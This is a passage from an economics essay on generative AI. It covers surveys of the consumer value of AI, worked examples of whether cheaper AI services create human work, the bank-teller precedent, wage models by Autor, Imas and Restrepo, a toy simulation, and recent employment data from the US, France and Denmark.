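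The economist Alex Imas wrote in March 2026 that revised national data were starting to show higher productivity from AI (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). But productivity figures don't separate new services from cheaper ways of providing old ones.

### What would people accept to give AI up?

Economists can avoid some of these problems by asking people how much AI is worth to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American AI users and offered each one a single randomly chosen amount, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. They used the share who refused each amount to build a demand curve, and from that estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from AI beyond what they pay for it.

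| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By comparison, consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025, according to an estimate the researchers cite. Any measure based on sales would therefore leave out most of the value.

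Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports an earlier estimate that put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue. Collis's remarks show that this estimate also used an average value of $98 a month. It may be too high, because a small survey in December 2024 found a median value of only 52 cents.

The averages depend heavily on a small share of users. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500, and the method counts each of them as valuing AI at $500. They account for nearly half of the $124.50 average. If they all valued AI at $1,000, the yearly total would be about $255 billion. If half of them refused for another reason, such as distrust of the offer, and value AI very little, the estimated total would fall by about a quarter.

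The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may use AI more than others. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A tenant with $20 to spend might refuse $200 to go without AI for a month, but a company could collect at most $20 from her. The surplus is therefore a poor guide to how much revenue new services could earn.

Competition between coworkers may also inflate the total. Almost half of the users surveyed used AI for work. An employee might demand a lot of money to give up AI if her colleagues kept it, but much less if they all had to give it up. Adding up individual answers would then overstate what AI is worth to the group.

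The answers also don't show whether people value AI for new services or for ones they already had. One person may value AI because it gives her legal advice she could never afford, and another because it writes the same emails faster. Asking people about particular uses, and what they did before, would help separate the two.

A newer survey puts the surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

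## Would the new markets create work for people?

Cheap AI adds hours of human work only if the number of purchases grows by a larger factor than the human time in each purchase shrinks. People can therefore gain a lot as customers and still lose as workers.

Suppose the financial planners in a city write 1,000 household plans a year and spend ten hours on each, or 10,000 hours in all. AI lowers the price, and sales grow tenfold to 10,000 plans. What happens to the planners depends on how much of their time each plan still needs:

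| Human time saved per plan | Human time left per plan | Total hours of human work | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours | 20,000 | twice as many |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 1,000 | one tenth |
| 100% | none | 0 | none |

At six minutes a plan, the planners would have to sell 100,000 plans to work as many hours as they did at the start. The same city could pass through all three rows as AI improves, so a hiring boom doesn't guarantee that the jobs will last.

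The optimistic case starts with the part of each job that AI can't do or that the law reserves for people. Radiologists, who still have to check and sign reports, have more work than they can handle even though AI has spread through their field.

### Bank tellers, cash machines and phones

Bank tellers are the standard precedent. Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over handing out cash, yet the number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated teller machine*. In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, the essayist David Oks (2026) explains why the number held up at first and later fell.

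A transaction cost a bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller, according to an extract from an essay in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs but the iPhone did*. Each branch needed fewer tellers, and banks opened more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, according to another extract in *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, a Hacker News discussion.

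The new branches roughly made up for the teller jobs lost to the machines, since two thirds as many tellers in each of 1.4 times as many branches comes to about 93% of the original number. Oks attributes some of those branches to deregulation rather than to cheaper banking. Soon afterwards, the number of full-time tellers rose from 301,000 in 2004 to 342,000 in 2007, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, an official data series.

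Then customers began to bank on their phones and had less reason to visit a branch. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* cites a Federal Reserve study that found 19% fewer branches in 2024 than in 2014. It puts the number of tellers in 2025 at 339,200, which is more than 40% below the 2010 figure if the two counts are comparable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035.

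The ATM took over one task inside the branch, while the iPhone made the branch unnecessary. AI could likewise take over one of a planner's tasks, such as drafting plans, or make the planner unnecessary if clients put their questions straight to a chatbot. Oks calls the ATM story "a comforting narrative" in a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, and says it is only the first half of what happened.

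### Which part of the job AI takes over

Workers who keep their jobs may still earn more or less than before. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two American occupations that both seemed likely to disappear when offices got computers 40 years ago:

| | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

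Software took over the filing and simple arithmetic that accounting clerks used to do. The remaining problems were difficult and fewer people could solve them, so the job paid more but employed fewer people. For inventory clerks, scanners and tracking systems took over the calculations that had required training and left mainly counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do that work, and competition among them held wages down. Total pay (wages multiplied by employment) fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and rose 2.4-fold for inventory clerks.

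The two researchers found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They judged the expertise a task needs by how specialised the words in its description are. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. The method can't rule out other causes. The growth of online shopping, for example, must have created many jobs for inventory clerks. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) cite some newer support from job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertised pay rose slightly after ChatGPT's release in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks.

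Low prices make the lower-paid outcome more likely in newly opened markets. A $30 fee for reading a lease covers at most six minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If the service needs half an hour of human time, perhaps to collect a tenant's papers and phone her landlord, the seller has to hire someone much cheaper and let AI supply the legal knowledge. Such a market could employ many people who could never have become lawyers, but it would pay them far less than lawyers earn.

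Autor and Thompson also reject the idea that people will run out of valuable new things to learn. They call it the "lump of expertise fallacy", after the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. But they warn that new expertise usually benefits different workers from those whose skills lost their value. For example, factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

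### What people do with the savings

Cheap AI can also create jobs outside the industry it changes. In the lease example, the lower price left tenants with $24,000 a year to spend on other things. Spending it in restaurants would give cooks and waiters more work, while spending it on AI-made films would create hardly any work for people.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects much of the money to be spent on work done by people. He thinks that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, richer buyers will spend more in what he calls the "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of its value. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs and live performers. These kinds of work already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

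His historical evidence comes from a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri of how economies moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Rising incomes accounted for more than 75% of the shift and changing prices for the rest. So people change the mix of things they buy as they get richer. Today the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

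Imas also ran experiments on why people might prefer human work. In one, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some people, chosen at random, wouldn't be allowed to have it. In another, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one, apparently because they assumed that AI could always make another. These results are good evidence about art and luxury goods, but they apply less clearly to nursing or childcare, where exclusivity is rarely why people want a particular carer.

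Philip Trammell, whose work on new products suggests the opposite, disagrees in a comment below the essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and we have become vastly richer since then, yet performers still receive almost none of our spending. Trammell thinks this is because inventors kept creating other things to buy. He therefore considers what billionaires buy today a poor guide to what everyone will buy after AI has invented many more products.

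The objection is strong against any forecast that people will keep a large share of total income. But Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, and argues only that it won't shrink to nothing. Even if he is right, most of these jobs lie outside the markets for cheap expertise. Few tenants, for example, care whether a person or a machine reads their lease, as long as it is read correctly.

### Would human work still pay?

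In an essay from early 2026, before the one on bank tellers, Oks argued that ordinary people needn't worry about losing their jobs to AI. He relied partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead over people is greatest and leave other work to them. He also expected slow-moving organisations to delay automation, demand to grow as prices fell, and people to use the new wealth to invent new kinds of work.

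His critics accepted much of this but were not reassured. Comparative advantage implies that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI protect their staff only until new companies built around AI win their customers. AI may lead to far more video, but a person who can make a commercial alone doesn't need a camera operator, an editor or a sound designer. Earlier automation also moved people from physical to mental work, which AI is now taking over. One reader replied that if wages fall, prices may fall too, so living standards depend on which falls faster.

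In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) models how much people would earn if AI could do every kind of work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grew without limit. He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. If the quantity of this work stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back the rest of the economy. This work might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

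AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never keep up with a growing economy. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but only because computing power is worth more in other uses. If a hotel could replace an hour of a receptionist's work with $12 of computing power, it would pay her at most $12 an hour, and she would keep her job if she accepted $9. The same limit applies to the pay of people who do bottleneck work alongside AI.

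The cap doesn't rise with the economy. Let *H* be the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and *Q* the computing power the economy actually has. Workers' share of total income can't exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Workers can receive at most half of all income when *Q* equals *H*, and at most 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Their share keeps falling towards zero as *Q* grows.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take a long time. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers together about 10^21, so the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job. In that case, *H* is smaller, and the cap on wages is lower and takes effect sooner.

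In Restrepo's model, workers' total earnings are at least as high as they were before AI. He reasons that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers elsewhere would have to pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that this fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy. The argument also covers only total earnings, so some people could lose a great deal. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, probably because workers there start out with plenty of machines and buildings, which raise their pay before AI arrives, while Restrepo's starting economy has only labour.

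Wages during the transition also depend on how much computing power is available. If it is scarce, firms automate gradually as it becomes affordable, and total wages rise throughout. If it is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. A group of workers may then earn high pay for the last task that only they can do, until AI learns it and their pay drops at once.

### A toy model of the next decade

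A discussion with Seb Krier of Google DeepMind led to a simple computer model of this transition, which the blog post *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* describes. The model covers only mental work and sorts it into five levels of difficulty. The share of each level that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve over time. Within that share, employers use whichever is cheaper, a person or AI. Users of the model choose how fast AI improves and spreads, how much computing power it needs, and how much new demand it creates. Different choices give very different results:

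| Scenario | In 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Early losses | Employment is 28% below its baseline. Pay falls for easier work and rises for harder work. | By 2040, total work has grown 4.5-fold, but not enough to keep human pay high. |
| Slow change | AI does about a seventh of the hours, and pay for the easiest work rises. | By 2040, AI does most of the work, but people still have full employment and rising pay. |
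| Rapid replacement | Total work grows enormously while AI quickly displaces people. | By 2034, almost nobody does mental work for a living. |

The amount of work grows in every scenario, so growth alone doesn't determine whether people have jobs. The results depend on the chosen assumptions and don't estimate how likely each future is. The post describes the model as an intuition pump rather than a forecasting tool. The model leaves out physical work and anything that buyers would insist on getting from a person, which is most of what Imas has in mind.

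In these scenarios, computing power hardly ever limits how many people AI replaces. If that is right, the sudden version of Restrepo's transition is more likely than the gradual one. But the conclusion depends on guesses about how much computing AI needs to do an hour of human work, from 100,000 tokens for routine tasks to 10 billion for frontier research. The writer says these guesses came mostly from "thin air and intuition", though a separate test used values a thousand times higher.

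Krier objected that the tasks within a job aren't so easy to separate. If a product depends on every task being done well, the tasks left to people gain value as AI gets better at the rest, and pay can rise until AI can do the entire job. According to the post, this could delay replacement and raise pay in the meantime, but employers will still choose AI once it can do everything the job requires for less money.

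### What has happened to jobs so far

American job growth has stalled, but there is no sign of mass unemployment. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that unemployment fell partly because the labour force was shrinking, and that hourly pay grew 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. These totals combine the effects of AI with everything else affecting the economy, so researchers look for differences between occupations. An early attempt, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

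The clearest change since then concerns young workers. In the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. The gap was 16% in the November 2025 version. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mostly to support their own work.

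That contrast fits the idea that jobs survive where people keep an essential part of the work. But the researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Steele and Cruz describe research that attributes the gap to remote work, which makes junior staff harder to train. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can do.

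*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment.

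The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Fewer people have also left their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is no different from that at other firms.

Studies conflict on whether AI affects pay. The American payroll study found that employers were adjusting the number of young workers rather than their base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found the reverse across 321 occupations. Real wage growth declined by 6.7% where people use AI most, with the largest decline among the lowest earners, and employment did not detectably change. These findings do not fit easily with Slok's forecast that cheaper services will create more jobs, although wage growth could slow temporarily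 before those jobs appear.

Steele and Cruz cite a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which the firms that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2% in two years, mostly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused the growth, because these firms spent only about $33 a month per employee on it. Successful firms may be quicker to buy new tools.

Denmark has much better data on what happens inside workplaces. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. AI had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use it. Users saved an average of only 2.8% of their working time.

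*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an updated version with data to December 2024, found that about 17% of chatbot users had new tasks where employers promoted AI, and about 8% where they did not. Yet using AI had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. There was also a decline among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others. That weakens the case that AI caused the early decline, though the data end before capable AI agents became common.

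Most of the new tasks are also not new services. About 35% of the AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure people used AI properly, and another 26% involved fitting AI into existing work. Many teachers reported they now had to detect homework written by AI, which takes up their time without giving pupils anything new.

New jobs are rarer than new tasks. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI. Those shares are only about 75 and 38 people, and the job-loss figure leaves out jobs that employers never advertised. The survey's examples of new jobs were AI data labeller and AI compliance specialist. Imas expects jobs looking after AI to be temporary.
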